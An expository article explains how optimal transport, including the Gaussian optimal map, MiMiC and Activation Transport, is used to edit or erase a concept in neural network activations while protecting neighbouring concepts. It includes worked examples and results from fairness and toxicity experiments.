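# Optimal transport for editing one concept in a neural network while leaving nearby concepts intact

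## Concepts as distributions, and the problem of moving one onto another at least cost

Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that studies how to move one distribution of mass onto another at the lowest total cost. Gaspard Monge posed its founding problem in 1781 while studying earthworks, and Leonid Kantorovich gave it its modern form in 1942 while working on economic planning. In recent years, researchers have used it to edit neural networks. A network represents a concept such as "cat" as a cloud of vectors, so an editor who wants to remove or replace the concept can treat the task as moving that cloud. Such edits can remove gender from a system that classifies professions, correct a fact that a language model has learned, or stop an image generator from drawing something. Each edit should leave the rest of what the network has learned intact, and the concepts closest to the edited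 one are the hardest to protect. Changing "cat", for example, is more likely to harm "lynx" or "tiger" than "parliament".

### Activations and probes

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list, called the layer's activation for the given input. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute one vector per token at each layer, so an activation is identified by its layer and token position. *Steering by Influence* (2026) denotes the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ of the text $z$ by $h_\ell(z,t) \in \mathbb{R}^D$, where the dimension $D$ is often several thousand.

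These activations aren't labeled with the concepts they represent, so researchers test whether they encode "cat" by training a probe, a classifier (usually linear) that takes activations as input and predicts whether the text was about a cat. The probe's accuracy has to be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. If a third of the test sentences are about cats, always guessing "no cat" is right about 67% of the time, so a probe with 67% accuracy gives no evidence that the activations encode "cat".

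A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that it is present only where the probe looked. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, showed this with the 2018 language model BERT and short biographies labeled for 28 professions and two genders. They took the directions that a logistic classifier used to predict gender, and found that a probe could predict gender as well from those directions alone as from the whole activation. When they removed those directions and trained a new probe on the remainder, it still recovered a good deal of gender information. BERT holds gender redundantly, so an editor who disables whatever one probe relies on may leave the concept largely in place.

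### Why a concept is a cloud

"Cat" has no single activation. A transformer mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, so the word "cat" in "my grandmother's cat" and in "the vet weighed the cat" produces two different vectors, and ten thousand sentences produce ten thousand. With $n$ of them, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the cloud is the distribution

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \delta_{x_i},$$

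where $\delta_{x}$ stands for one unit of mass at the point $x$. Each activation carries a weight of $1/n$. More generally, each value of a concept has its own distribution: in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) the representations $X$ that go with the value $a_i$ of a concept $A$ follow the distribution $P(X \mid A = a_i)$.

The usual shortcut is to summarise a concept's activations in one vector, the difference between the average activation with the concept and the average without it. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) treats that vector as a strong baseline. But averaging discards the spread of the activations, which reflects how one cat sentence differs from another. *Beyond Single Concept Vector* (2024) instead models a concept as a Gaussian distribution. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* that one Gaussian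 is often too simple, because a concept can appear differently in different contexts and its activations can form separate clusters.

### Switching, erasing and replacing

Naowarat and colleagues define a concept as the set of possible outcomes of a random variable. In their data, gender has two outcomes and profession has 28. "Cat" can be defined the same way, with the outcomes "the text is about a cat" and "the text is not about a cat". An editor can change such a concept in several distinct ways.

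The editor moves the activations of sentences that mention a cat onto the distribution of activations from comparable sentences that don't. The later layers then process the edited activations as if no cat had been mentioned. Sentences that don't mention a cat need no edit.

Erasing goes further and removes the distinction between cat sentences and other sentences. After the edit, both should give activations with the same distribution, so that no probe can do better than always guessing the most common answer. (An edit that defeats only linear probes is weaker but often useful.) *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* states the aim in terms of mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. An erasure function turns $X$ into $Z$ so that $I(Z;A) \approx 0$ while $I(Z;X)$ stays high. The second condition is needed because a function that sends every activation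 to the zero vector would meet the first, but it would erase all other information along with "cat".

Replacing moves the cat cloud onto the cloud of another concept, such as "dog", so that the network treats a text about a cat as a text about a dog. *SAKE* (2025) does something similar to edit facts in language models. It collects a source and a destination distribution of hidden states, fits a transport map between them, and at run time replaces the last hidden state of the prompt's final token with the mapped vector.

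Mathematically, replacing and switching are the same operation, one distribution moved onto another, and they differ only in where the destination comes from. That destination is the reference distribution, and the concept under edit is the target concept. (Textbooks on transport tend to use "target" for the destination, which is an invitation to confusion here.)

### Neighbouring concepts

For a model $M$ that assigns a concept label to each input, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) defines the ideal erasure of a concept $c$ as a model $M'$ whose label differs from $M(x)$ whenever $M(x) = c$ and equals $M(x)$ otherwise. This definition treats all other concepts alike, but in practice some are much more at risk of being changed by the edit than others. A neighbouring concept is one that should survive the edit but is especially at risk.

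Another concept may lie close to the target, in meaning or in the space of activations, as with "lynx" and "tiger". *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) studies this case in image generators by erasing "horse", with "pony", "donkey" and "deer" as neighbours and "castle" and "car" as controls. The distributions of close concepts often overlap. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* compared the activations of single neurons across concepts and found that some neurons separated the concepts well, while others gave distributions that overlapped considerably. Where the distributions for "cat" and "lynx" overlap, the activation alone is not enough to tell which animal the text was about.

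A neighbour may also differ from the target in meaning but be correlated with it in the data. Gender and profession are the standard example. "Nurse" and "woman" mean different things, but they appear together often enough in a collection of biographies for a network to store them in related ways. For "cat", the correlated neighbours would include sofas, vets and pet food.

Editing concept $A$ can damage concept $B$, making $B$ a neighbour of $A$, even if editing $B$ leaves $A$ intact. When Naowarat and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations, a probe could read profession about as well as before. When they erased profession with LEACE, a widely used erasure method, gender became noticeably harder to read. They attribute the asymmetry to size: a concept with two outcomes occupies a single direction, which is unlikely to coincide with the directions of other concepts, whereas 28 professions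 occupy many more directions. They also point out that if two concepts are fundamentally entangled, no choice of directions will separate them cleanly. An evaluation therefore has to edit the same concept that will be edited in practice and measure the effect on the others.

### Monge's problem

Let $\mu$ be the distribution of cat activations and $\nu$ the reference distribution. A map $T$ gives every activation $x$ a new position $T(x)$. It is a transport map if the moved points follow $\nu$, which mathematicians write as $T_\sharp \mu = \nu$ and spell out as

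$$\nu(B) = \mu(\{x : T(x) \in B\}) \quad \text{for every region } B.$$

The share of cat activations that lands in any region must equal the share of the reference distribution already there. Many maps satisfy this, and Monge's problem is to find the cheapest. With squared distance as the cost it reads

$$\min_{T \,:\, T_\sharp \mu = \nu} \int |x - T(x)|^2 \, d\mu(x).$$

In words: of all the maps that turn the cat cloud into the reference cloud, find the one with the smallest average squared displacement.

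Suppose an activation is a single number. Three cat sentences give 1, 2 and 3, and three reference sentences give 4, 6 and 8. There are six ways to move the cat values onto the reference values, one to one.

| Destinations of 1, 2 and 3 | Displacements | Average squared displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 6, 8 | 3, 4, 5 | 50/3 ≈ 16.7 |
| 4, 8, 6 | 3, 6, 3 | 18 |
| 6, 4, 8 | 5, 2, 5 | 18 |
| 6, 8, 4 | 5, 6, 1 | 62/3 ≈ 20.7 |
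| 8, 4, 6 | 7, 2, 3 | 62/3 ≈ 20.7 |
| 8, 6, 4 | 7, 4, 1 | 22 |

The sorted order is the cheapest and the reverse order the dearest. This is no accident of the numbers. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, proves it with an exchange argument. Take two source points $x < x'$ whose destinations are crossed, so that $x$ goes to the larger value $y'$ and $x'$ to the smaller value $y$. Uncrossing them changes the total squared displacement by

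$$(x-y')^2 + (x'-y)^2 - (x-y)^2 - (x'-y')^2 = 2(x'-x)(y'-y) > 0,$$

which is a saving. Any order with a crossing in it can therefore be improved, and the sorted order is the only one without a crossing. In the example, uncrossing 1 and 3 in the bottom row saves $2 \cdot 2 \cdot 4 = 16$ in total, and that is exactly the gap between $66$ and $50$.

The minimum squared cost between two distributions also splits into two parts, which Peyré shows are the squared distance between their means and the minimum squared cost between the same distributions after centring both at zero. The means here are 2 and 6, so the shift accounts for 16 of the 16.7, and stretching $\{-1, 0, 1\}$ into $\{-2, 0, 2\}$ accounts for the remaining 2/3. An edit that only adds the difference between the means produces $\{5, 6, 7\}$, which has the target's mean but not its spread.

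Sorting is fast even though $n$ points have $n!$ possible orders, which is already more than $10^{18}$ for 20 points. But sorting only works for points on a line. Vectors with thousands of coordinates have no natural order, so matching them requires other methods.

### Kantorovich's relaxation

Monge's version breaks down as soon as the masses do not fit together. Let the reference consist of two points, 4 and 8, with weight 1/2 each. The three cat activations weigh 1/3 each, and no assignment of whole thirds will ever make a half. Kantorovich's remedy was to let mass split. In place of a map he used a coupling, a table $P$ whose entry $P_{ij}$ is the amount of mass that goes from source point $x_i$ to destination $y_j$. The entries must be non-negative, each row must add up to the weight $a_i$ of its source point, and each column to the weight $b_j$ of its destination. Among all such tables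 one looks for

$$\min_{P} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, |x_i - y_j|^2.$$

In the example, the third of the mass at 1 moves to 4, the third at 3 moves to 8, and the third at the middle activation splits equally between 4 and 8. The average squared displacement is 18.

For general distributions the table becomes a joint distribution $\pi$ on pairs $(x, y)$ in which $x$ on its own follows $\mu$ and $y$ on its own follows $\nu$. Writing $\Pi(\mu,\nu)$ for the set of all such couplings,

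$$W_2(\mu,\nu) = \left( \min_{\pi \in \Pi(\mu,\nu)} \int |x-y|^2 \, d\pi(x,y) \right)^{1/2}.$$

The 2-Wasserstein distance is the square root of the smallest average squared displacement that turns $\mu$ into $\nu$. Between $\{1,2,3\}$ and $\{4,6,8\}$ it is $\sqrt{50/3}$, or about 4.08. For distributions with finite variance it is a metric, which means that it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, it is the same in both directions, and it is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third distribution.

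Under the relaxation, a coupling always exists, because every source point can spread its mass over all the destinations in proportion to their weights. In the three-point example, this coupling has a cost of 58/3, about 19.3, so it is feasible but not good. A least-cost coupling also always exists, whereas Monge's problem may have no optimal solution. For finite samples, finding a least-cost coupling is a linear program, for which there are mature algorithms. Between $n$ source points and $m$ destinations, some optimal coupling uses at most $n + m - 1$ of the $nm$ possible routes.

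A coupling cannot always be used directly as an edit, because at run time the network needs one output vector for each input vector, and a coupling may send half of a point's mass to 4 and half to 8. But with equally many points of equal weight on both sides, some optimal coupling is a one-to-one assignment. Yann Brenier also proved that if $\mu$ has a density and both distributions have finite variance, the optimal coupling for squared distance is unique and comes from a map. Between two Gaussians, that map has a closed formula. Real activations are finite samples, though, usually in unequal numbers, so an editor has to assume a shape for the distributions or turn a coupling back into a map.

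### Squared displacement as a measure of disturbance

One reason to choose the least-cost map is to limit disruption. Abdullaev and colleagues describe optimal transport as a principled way to define the "least disruptive" transformation that aligns two distributions. Work on concept erasure relies on a similar idea. According to *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), LEACE chooses the valid eraser that distorts the representation least. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) states that all erasure methods try to balance successful erasure against the size of the change to the original embedding.

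The small example shows why the cost matters. The sorted and reverse assignments produce the same cloud, $\{4, 6, 8\}$, so the result alone doesn't distinguish them. But suppose that position within the cat cloud also reflects something else about the sentence, such as how formal it is. The sorted map keeps the most casual sentence the most casual, while the reverse map flips the order and corrupts information that had nothing to do with cats. Minimizing the cost rules out the reverse map, which matching the distributions alone would allow.

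A second argument concerns the later layers. If their output changes by at most $L$ times the displacement of the activation, then the average squared change in output is at most $L^2$ times the transport cost. A low transport cost therefore limits the average change in output for activations in $\mu$, but the limit is weak when $L$ is large, which it can be.

The cost uses squared distance because plain distance does not distinguish between the maps in the example. Every destination there lies above every source point, so all six assignments have the same average displacement of 4, and the sorted map and the reverse one have the same cost. With squared distance, one move of 7 and one of 1 cost more than two moves of 4. By Pythagoras, squared distance is also the sum of the squared movements in perpendicular directions, so any sideways movement that does not help to reach the reference distribution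 adds to the cost.

Squared length is a debatable measure of disturbance, however, because it treats all directions alike. A long move in one direction may have no effect on the network, while a short move in another has a large one. The size of a move also does not show whether the edit worked. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* reports that six erasure methods shifted the activations of "horse" prompts by average distances of roughly 6 to 16, and cautions that displacement does not measure the quality of the erasure.

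The more serious gap is that the optimal transport problem leaves out the activations the edit is meant to protect. *Steering by Influence* says an edit should move the concept's activations while disturbing those that serve logic and broader reasoning as little as possible, and it offers optimal transport as the formal version of that aim. But Monge's problem contains $\mu$, $\nu$ and a map between them, and Kantorovich's replaces the map with a coupling. Neither includes activations unrelated to the concept, or those for a nearby concept such as "lynx". Peyré notes that a transport map may take arbitrary values away from the source points. If a lynx sentence is at 2.5 in the one-dimensional example, an optimal map can therefore leave it there or send it to 1,000, and the cost is 50/3 either way. What happens to the lynx depends on how the editor extends the solution beyond the three cats.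 The obvious extension is the straight line through the sorted pairs, $T(x) = 2x + 2$. If the editor applies it to every activation, the lynx moves to 7, in the middle of the reference cloud.

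## The optimal map between two Gaussian concept distributions

The straight line $T(x) = 2x + 2$, which carried the cat values 1, 2 and 3 onto 4, 6 and 8, subtracts the cat mean, multiplies by the ratio of the two standard deviations, and adds the reference mean. The same steps work for activations with thousands of coordinates if both clouds are Gaussian, with a matrix in place of the ratio. A Gaussian distribution is determined by its mean and its covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and records how pairs of coordinates vary together in its other entries. An affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a vector, turns one Gaussian into another, so an affine map that matches the reference mean and covariance matches the whole reference distribution.

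### The map and its cost

Let the target concept's activations have mean $m_1$ and covariance $S_1$, and let the reference distribution have mean $m_2$ and covariance $S_2$. The cheapest transport map between them, the Gaussian optimal map, is

$$T(x) = m_2 + A(x - m_1), \qquad A = S_1^{-1/2}\left(S_1^{1/2} S_2\, S_1^{1/2}\right)^{1/2} S_1^{-1/2}.$$

Here $S^{1/2}$ is the symmetric matrix with non-negative eigenvalues whose square is $S$. If $S$ is diagonal, $S^{1/2}$ is the square root of each entry.

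We can check the formula by computing the covariance after multiplying by $A$, which is $A S_1 A$. The inner factors $S_1^{-1/2} S_1 S_1^{-1/2}$ cancel, and the two square roots multiply to $S_1^{1/2} S_2 S_1^{1/2}$. The outer factors reduce this to $S_2$, so the map produces the reference distribution.

Among the maps that produce the same cloud, $T$ moves points the smallest mean squared distance, because $A$ is symmetric and has positive eigenvalues, which makes $T$ the gradient of a convex function. Ansari and Rüschendorf (2026), in *Quadratic Wasserstein transport for elliptical distributions*, recall the classical theorem that any map with this property is optimal in this sense. On a line, the gradient of a convex function is a non-decreasing function, so the theorem generalises the rule that an optimal map has no crossings.

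The squared 2-Wasserstein distance is then

$$W_2^2 = |m_1 - m_2|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left(S_1 + S_2 - 2\left(S_1^{1/2} S_2\, S_1^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. As on the line, the cost splits into a shift and a reshaping, and the second part is called the Bures term. If the two clouds have the same principal axes, the Bures term is the sum, over those axes, of the squared difference between the standard deviations.

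Now suppose that the covariances are equal, $S_1 = S_2 = S$. The bracket becomes $S^2$, its root is $S$, and $A$ reduces to the identity matrix. The Bures term vanishes and the map becomes

$$T(x) = x + (m_2 - m_1),$$

which is the difference in means, the most common edit of all. Abdullaev and colleagues read this as exposing an assumption in that edit: it is the optimal map only if the two clouds have the same shape and differ in position alone. (If they do, the shift is optimal even when neither cloud is Gaussian.) They doubt that activations usually oblige, since two concepts can differ in how their coordinates spread and correlate. SAKE, the method for editing facts, uses the full affine map.

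### A worked example

Take activations with two coordinates. The target concept has mean $(0,0)$ and covariance $\operatorname{diag}(1,4)$, so its standard deviations are 1 and 2 and the cloud is tall. The reference has mean $(3,0)$ and covariance $\operatorname{diag}(4,1)$, so it is wide. The first coordinate has to spread to twice its width and the second has to shrink to half, which gives $A = \operatorname{diag}(2, 1/2)$ and

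$$T(x,y) = (3 + 2x,\; y/2).$$

The squared distance is $3^2 + (1-2)^2 + (2-1)^2 = 11$. Adding the difference in means moves each point a squared distance of 9 but leaves the cloud tall. The shifted cloud is still at a squared distance of 2 from the reference, which is the Bures term that the shift does not reduce.

The two edits also move individual activations differently. The shift moves every point by 3, while the Gaussian optimal map leaves $(-3,0)$ in place and moves $(10,0)$ by 13, to $(23,0)$. The map's displacement at any point $x$ is $(m_2 - m_1) + (A - I)(x - m_1)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so it can grow without limit as $x$ gets further from the target mean. This does little harm inside the target cloud, where few points lie far from the mean, but it matters a good deal when an editor applies the map to other activations.

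### Whitening and recolouring

A more obvious way to match a mean and a covariance is to whiten the target cloud and then recolour it. Whitening centres the cloud and multiplies it by $S_1^{-1/2}$, which gives it variance 1 in every direction. Recolouring multiplies the result by $S_2^{1/2}$ and adds $m_2$. If both clouds are Gaussian, this also produces the reference distribution exactly.

Infinitely many other maps also carry one Gaussian onto the other. A whitened Gaussian cloud is round, so rotating it before recolouring leaves the final cloud unchanged. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2019) made this point in *A Closed-form Solution to Universal Style Transfer*, which is about repainting a photograph in the style of another picture. They treated the features that a vision network computes for the two images as Gaussian clouds. Any matrix of the form $S_2^{1/2} Q\, S_1^{-1/2}$, with $Q$ orthogonal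 (a rotation or reflection), matches the covariances, but the resulting pictures varied greatly when $Q$ was random.

In the worked example, one choice of $Q$ turns the tall cloud on its side, sending $(x,y)$ to $(3-y,\,x)$. This produces the same wide cloud as before, but the average squared displacement is 19 instead of 11, and the second coordinate now encodes whatever the first one did.

To pick one map out of the family, Lu and colleagues added the requirement that the features move as little as possible. When one expands the average squared displacement, everything except the covariance between the old and new features is fixed, so the cheapest map is the one that keeps old and new as strongly aligned as it can. That requirement leads to the formula for $A$ above. Mroueh (2019), in *Wasserstein Style Transfer*, gives an equivalent description of the Bures term, as the smallest value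 of

$$\left\| S_1^{1/2} - S_2^{1/2} Q \right\|_F^2$$

over all orthogonal $Q$, where the norm is the sum of the squared entries. This quantity is also the reshaping cost of the map with that $Q$. Plain whitening and recolouring sets $Q$ to the identity, and the optimal map uses the best $Q$.

Mroueh shows that the two maps coincide when the covariance matrices commute, that is, when they share a set of principal axes. The matrices in the worked example commute. For an example where they don't, take a target cloud with standard deviations 1 and 4 along the axes and a reference cloud of the same shape and mean, turned by 45 degrees. The mean squared distance that points move is about 9.96 for turning the whole cloud, 9 for whitening and recolouring, and about 7.43 for the Gaussian optimal map. Lu and colleagues observe that the whitening step alone changes the features as little as whitening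 can. However, nothing limits the change after both steps.

### What mean matching and covariance matching guarantee

In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) applied these maps to language models. They looked for the affine edit that makes the two groups indistinguishable by a specified criterion while changing the target concept's activations as little as possible and leaving all other activations unchanged.

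Singh and colleagues' first version requires only that the two means agree. The solution is to shift one distribution by the difference in means, which justified a method people already used because it worked. A theorem from the work on LEACE adds that once the means are equal, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. This holds for any convex loss, including the logistic loss that most probes minimise.

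The guarantee covers loss, not accuracy. After the mean shift in the worked example, the first coordinate has mean 3 in both clouds, but its standard deviation is 1 for the edited activations and 2 for the reference. A rule that labels an activation "reference" when its first coordinate exceeds 4.5 is right about 93% of the edited activations and 23% of the reference ones, or 58% on average, which is better than chance. Training a logistic probe would not find this rule. A probe that uses squared coordinates can reach about 70% accuracy by comparing an activation's vertical and horizontal distances from the centre.

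The second version requires the covariances to agree as well. Singh and colleagues call the resulting edit MiMiC, for "Minimally Modified Counterfactuals", and its formula is the Gaussian optimal map. In the worked example it defeats every probe, since the two clouds coincide. (A remark in the appendix says that the constraints on mean and covariance already determine the map, so that minimising the change is irrelevant. That is a slip. The quarter turn satisfies both constraints, at a cost of 19. The formula itself is correct.)

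Singh and colleagues prove that, for distributions of any shape, MiMiC removes "bias by neighbours" in expectation, meaning that two activations from the same group are, on average, no closer together than two from different groups. This property is fairly weak. The mean shift already has it in the worked example, where the average squared distance is 10 both within the edited cloud and between the clouds, yet a probe with squares still gets 70%. Singh and colleagues caution that an average over the whole distribution can hide bias in local neighbourhoods.

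### The fairness experiments

Singh and colleagues tested both edits on models that are now several generations old. The first test used the same kind of labelled biographies that Naowarat and colleagues later used to study erasure. The edit moved the activations of men's biographies onto those of women's. Because the edit was meant only for men's biographies, Singh and colleagues used a small neural network as a gate, which selects the activations to edit. The network identified gender correctly 96.8% of the time.

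Singh and colleagues then trained a logistic classifier to predict profession from the edited activations. For each profession, they calculated the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised it correctly. Their measure of bias is the root mean square of these gaps over all professions. Each cell below gives this bias, followed by the classifier's accuracy on profession.

| Model | No edit | LEACE | Difference in means | MiMiC |
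|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155; 79.9% | 0.137; 79.7% | 0.141; 79.7% | 0.093; 78.5% |
| GPT-2 | 0.168; 67.6% | 0.093; 67.0% | 0.094; 67.0% | 0.070; 66.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.143; 78.6% | 0.133; 79.5% | 0.139; 79.7% | 0.085; 78.3% |

MiMiC reduced the gap most in all three models. In BERT and Llama 2, the difference in means barely reduced it, which suggests that much of the bias in those models depended on more than the means. After MiMiC, only about 52% of an activation's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender label, which is roughly chance.

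Accuracy on profession, the neighbouring concept, fell by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points under MiMiC. The loss was 1.0 to 1.4 points greater than with the difference in means. This is a modest loss, but the test is lenient because the classifier trained on the edited activations and could adapt to wherever the edit had put the information about professions. The later layers of a language model cannot adapt in this way.

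In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues increased the correlation between target and neighbour. They used tweets in African-American English or Standard American English, labelled positive or negative. They kept both labels balanced overall but varied the share of African-American English tweets that were positive from 50% to 95%. They then mapped Llama 2's activations for the Standard American English tweets onto those for the African-American English tweets and trained a sentiment classifier.

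Without an edit, the gap between dialects rose from 0.064 to 0.193 as the data became more skewed. With either edit it mostly stayed below 0.05, although it reached 0.086 with MiMiC and 0.069 with the difference in means at the most skewed setting. Accuracy on sentiment is the more worrying part. At 50% MiMiC hardly changed it, from 84.5% to 83.8%, but at 95% it fell from 90.7% to 64.7%, and the difference in means did exactly as badly. (These are the appendix's figures. The main text gives somewhat lower accuracies, with the same pattern.)

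Some of that fall is desirable, because the unedited classifier could use dialect as a shortcut to sentiment. But a classifier could predict sentiment at about 84% without the shortcut, so the edit must also have removed real information about sentiment. A simple model may explain why. Suppose that dialect and sentiment each add a fixed vector to an activation, and let $p$ be the share of African-American English tweets that are positive. The difference between the dialect means is then the dialect vector plus $(2p-1)$ times the sentiment vector. At $p = 0.95$, adding this difference to the activations of Standard American English tweets also moves them nine-tenths of the way from negative to positive. Only $1 - (2p-1)^2$, or 19%, of the original distance between the sentiment means remains. Matching covariances can't fix this, because MiMiC still shifts the mean by the same vector.

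### The toxicity experiment

In the third experiment, Singh and colleagues edited text generation in GPT-2 Large. They fitted the maps on online comments with human toxicity labels, using the hidden state at each comment's last token. During generation they applied the edit at every step, but only to hidden states closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. They drew 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts and scored the continuations with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier.

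They also applied the edits to every hidden state, without the gate. The table gives the share of continuations that counted as toxic and two measures of perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes less predictable to a language model. The first is a larger GPT-2's perplexity on the continuations, and the second is the edited model's perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

| Edit | Toxic share | Perplexity of continuations | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
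|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 24.7 | 22.6 |
| Difference in means, gated | 0.16 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| MiMiC, gated | 0.09 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Difference in means, everywhere | 0.11 | 32.4 | 23.7 |
| MiMiC, everywhere | 0.03 | 36.4 | 54.0 |

With the gate, MiMiC cut toxicity by almost two-thirds but made the text somewhat less fluent. DExperts, which steers generation with additional trained models, did better, reducing the toxic share to 0.02 with a perplexity of 27.2. Singh and colleagues point out, however, that MiMiC needs no fine-tuning, and no gradients while the model runs. They suspect that its results suffered because they fitted it on the last tokens of complete comments but applied it in the middle of sentences.

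The last row matters most for neighbouring concepts. Applied everywhere, the difference in means raised perplexity on Wikipedia by about one point, while MiMiC more than doubled it. This is probably because displacement grows with distance, as in the worked example. A shift moves an encyclopaedia sentence by a fixed amount, but an affine map can move it much further if it lies far from the toxic comments. MiMiC is the better map inside the target cloud but was far worse outside it, and the editor could not have predicted this from the transport problem.

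### When the activations are not Gaussian

Real activations are not Gaussian. Mroueh acknowledged this for image features but still used the formula, which is defensible because many of its guarantees don't depend on the shape of the distributions.

An affine map changes means and covariances in the same way for every distribution, so the edited activations have mean $m_2$ and covariance $S_2$ even when the original activations are not Gaussian, provided that $S_1$ is invertible. The guarantee against linear probes and the one about average distances therefore still hold.

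*Choosing the basis to compare multivariate distributions* (del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and colleagues, 2026) states that the squared distance between any two distributions with finite variance is at least the value the Gaussian cost formula gives for their means and covariances. *On Wasserstein distances for affine transformations of random vectors* (2023) traces this bound to Dowson and Landau and to Gelbrich, after whom most authors name it. If $S_1$ is invertible, equality holds only when the map $T$ carries the first distribution exactly onto the second. So no edit, linear or not, can give the target activations the reference mean and covariance at a lower transport cost than $T$.

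When the concept distributions are not Gaussian, the formula matches their means and covariances but not necessarily the full distributions. Suppose that activations are single numbers, that the target concept is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and that half of the reference values equal $-1$ and half equal $1$. The reference also has mean 0 and variance 1, so the formula gives a distance of zero and a map that changes nothing. The true optimal map sends every negative value to $-1$ and every positive value to $1$, with a mean squared displacement of about 0.40. Concepts that form several clusters need a more flexible map like this one.

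The affine map can also fail for distributions without clusters. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) notes that the map is optimal within families of elliptical distributions, whose density is constant on ellipsoids, as a Gaussian's is. Del Barrio and colleagues show that, for a family made of stretched copies of a single shape, the formula is exact for every pair only if the family is elliptical, correcting several earlier papers that claimed any shape would do. In their example, the map carries one stretched disc exactly onto another, but when they stretched a square in two different ways, it turned the first quadrilateral into one that did not match the second.

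The formula can fail even for two elliptical clouds if one has heavier tails. Peyré warns that the Bures term then understates the squared distance due to reshaping, and Ansari and Rüschendorf work out by how much. They compare, among other cases, a Gaussian with a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values much more often. If both have the same mean and covariance, the formula again gives a distance of zero. For a covariance with two distinct eigenvalues, they approximate the true squared distance as about 20% of the total variance in 2 dimensions, 24% in 10, 33% in 100 and 40% in a million. The error therefore grows with dimension, and activations have thousands of dimensions. In high dimensions, a probe that measures only the distance from the mean could separate two such clouds almost perfectly, because nearly all points of the Gaussian lie at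 about the same distance from its centre, while those of the heavy-tailed cloud do not.

Estimating the covariances from examples is also difficult. An activation in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 coordinates, so each covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and with 4,096 examples or fewer the estimate of $S_1$ has no inverse. Singh and colleagues first compressed their Llama 2 activations to 768 dimensions. Mroueh suggests replacing the inverse with a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only along directions in which the examples vary. The formula then gives an answer, but a linear map can't create spread in a direction where the target examples have none, so the covariances still disagree after the edit wherever the reference varies and the target sample doesn't.

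## Transport one coordinate at a time

A few hundred example sentences are far too few to estimate the covariance matrices that the Gaussian optimal map requires. A simpler approach ignores the covariances between coordinates and solves a separate one-dimensional transport problem for each coordinate, so an activation with 4,096 coordinates requires solving 4,096 such problems.

### The quantile map

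On a line, the optimal map has no crossings, so it keeps the source values in order. If 30% of the source mass lies at or below $x$, then 30% of the reference mass must lie at or below $T(x)$. Let $F_\mu(x)$ be the share of source mass at or below $x$, which is the source's cumulative distribution function. Let $Q_\nu(u)$ be the smallest value with at least a share $u$ of the reference mass at or below it, which is the reference's quantile function. The optimal map is then

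$$T(x) = Q_\nu(F_\mu(x)).$$

If the cat values are 1, 2 and 3 and the reference values are 4, 6 and 8, two-thirds of the cat values are at or below 2. The smallest reference value with two-thirds of the reference values at or below it is 6, so 2 moves to 6. The same rule works for smooth distributions of any shape. When the mass at one source value has to be split between reference values, matching cumulative shares still gives the optimal coupling.

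### Activation Transport

*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2025) turned this into an editing method called Activation Transport (AcT). To remove a concept, AcT runs the network on sentences with the concept and on an equal number without it. For each sentence, it averages each coordinate over the tokens, which gives one number per coordinate.

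For each coordinate, AcT sorts the two lists and pairs the values by rank. Storing a full quantile function for every coordinate would take too much memory, so AcT fits a straight line $T(a) = \omega a + \beta$ through the pairs by least squares. If $\tilde a_{(i)}$ and $\tilde b_{(i)}$ are the sorted source and reference values after subtracting their means $m_a$ and $m_b$, then

$$\omega = \frac{\sum_i \tilde a_{(i)} \tilde b_{(i)}}{\sum_i \tilde a_{(i)}^2}, \qquad \beta = m_b - \omega m_a.$$

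(A 2024 preprint of the same paper mistakenly puts the reference values in the denominator.) In the cat example, $\omega = 4/2 = 2$ and $\beta = 6 - 4 = 2$, which recovers $T(x) = 2x + 2$.

AcT's line differs slightly from the one-dimensional Gaussian map, whose slope is the ratio of the standard deviations. AcT's slope is that ratio multiplied by the correlation between the two sorted lists, so it is smaller whenever the lists differ in shape. If the reference values were 4, 4 and 10, AcT would fit a slope of 3, while the Gaussian formula would give about 3.46. AcT's line fits the paired values more closely, but the edited values are less spread out than the reference values.

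When removing a concept, AcT applies the line only to values between the smallest and largest source values, because the examples give no evidence about how to move values outside that range. Without this limit, perplexity rose further in a test on toxic text. However, the cut-off is abrupt, so in the cat example 3 moves to 8 while 3.1 does not move.

AcT usually edits many layers, and an edit to one layer changes the activations of the next. It therefore fits the first layer, runs the sentences again with that edit in place, fits the second layer to the new activations, and so on. The measured benefit was small. On one model, 0.56% of continuations were toxic with refitting and 0.65% without it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

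The user finally sets a strength $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and the edit becomes

$$T_\lambda(a) = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\, T(a).$$

At $\lambda = 1/2$, the cat value 2 moves to 4, halfway to its destination.

### Experiments with language models and image generators

Rodríguez and colleagues first used AcT to reduce toxic text in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, two language models released in 2024. They gave each model 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic continuations and scored the continuations with a classifier. They also measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where random guessing scores 25%.

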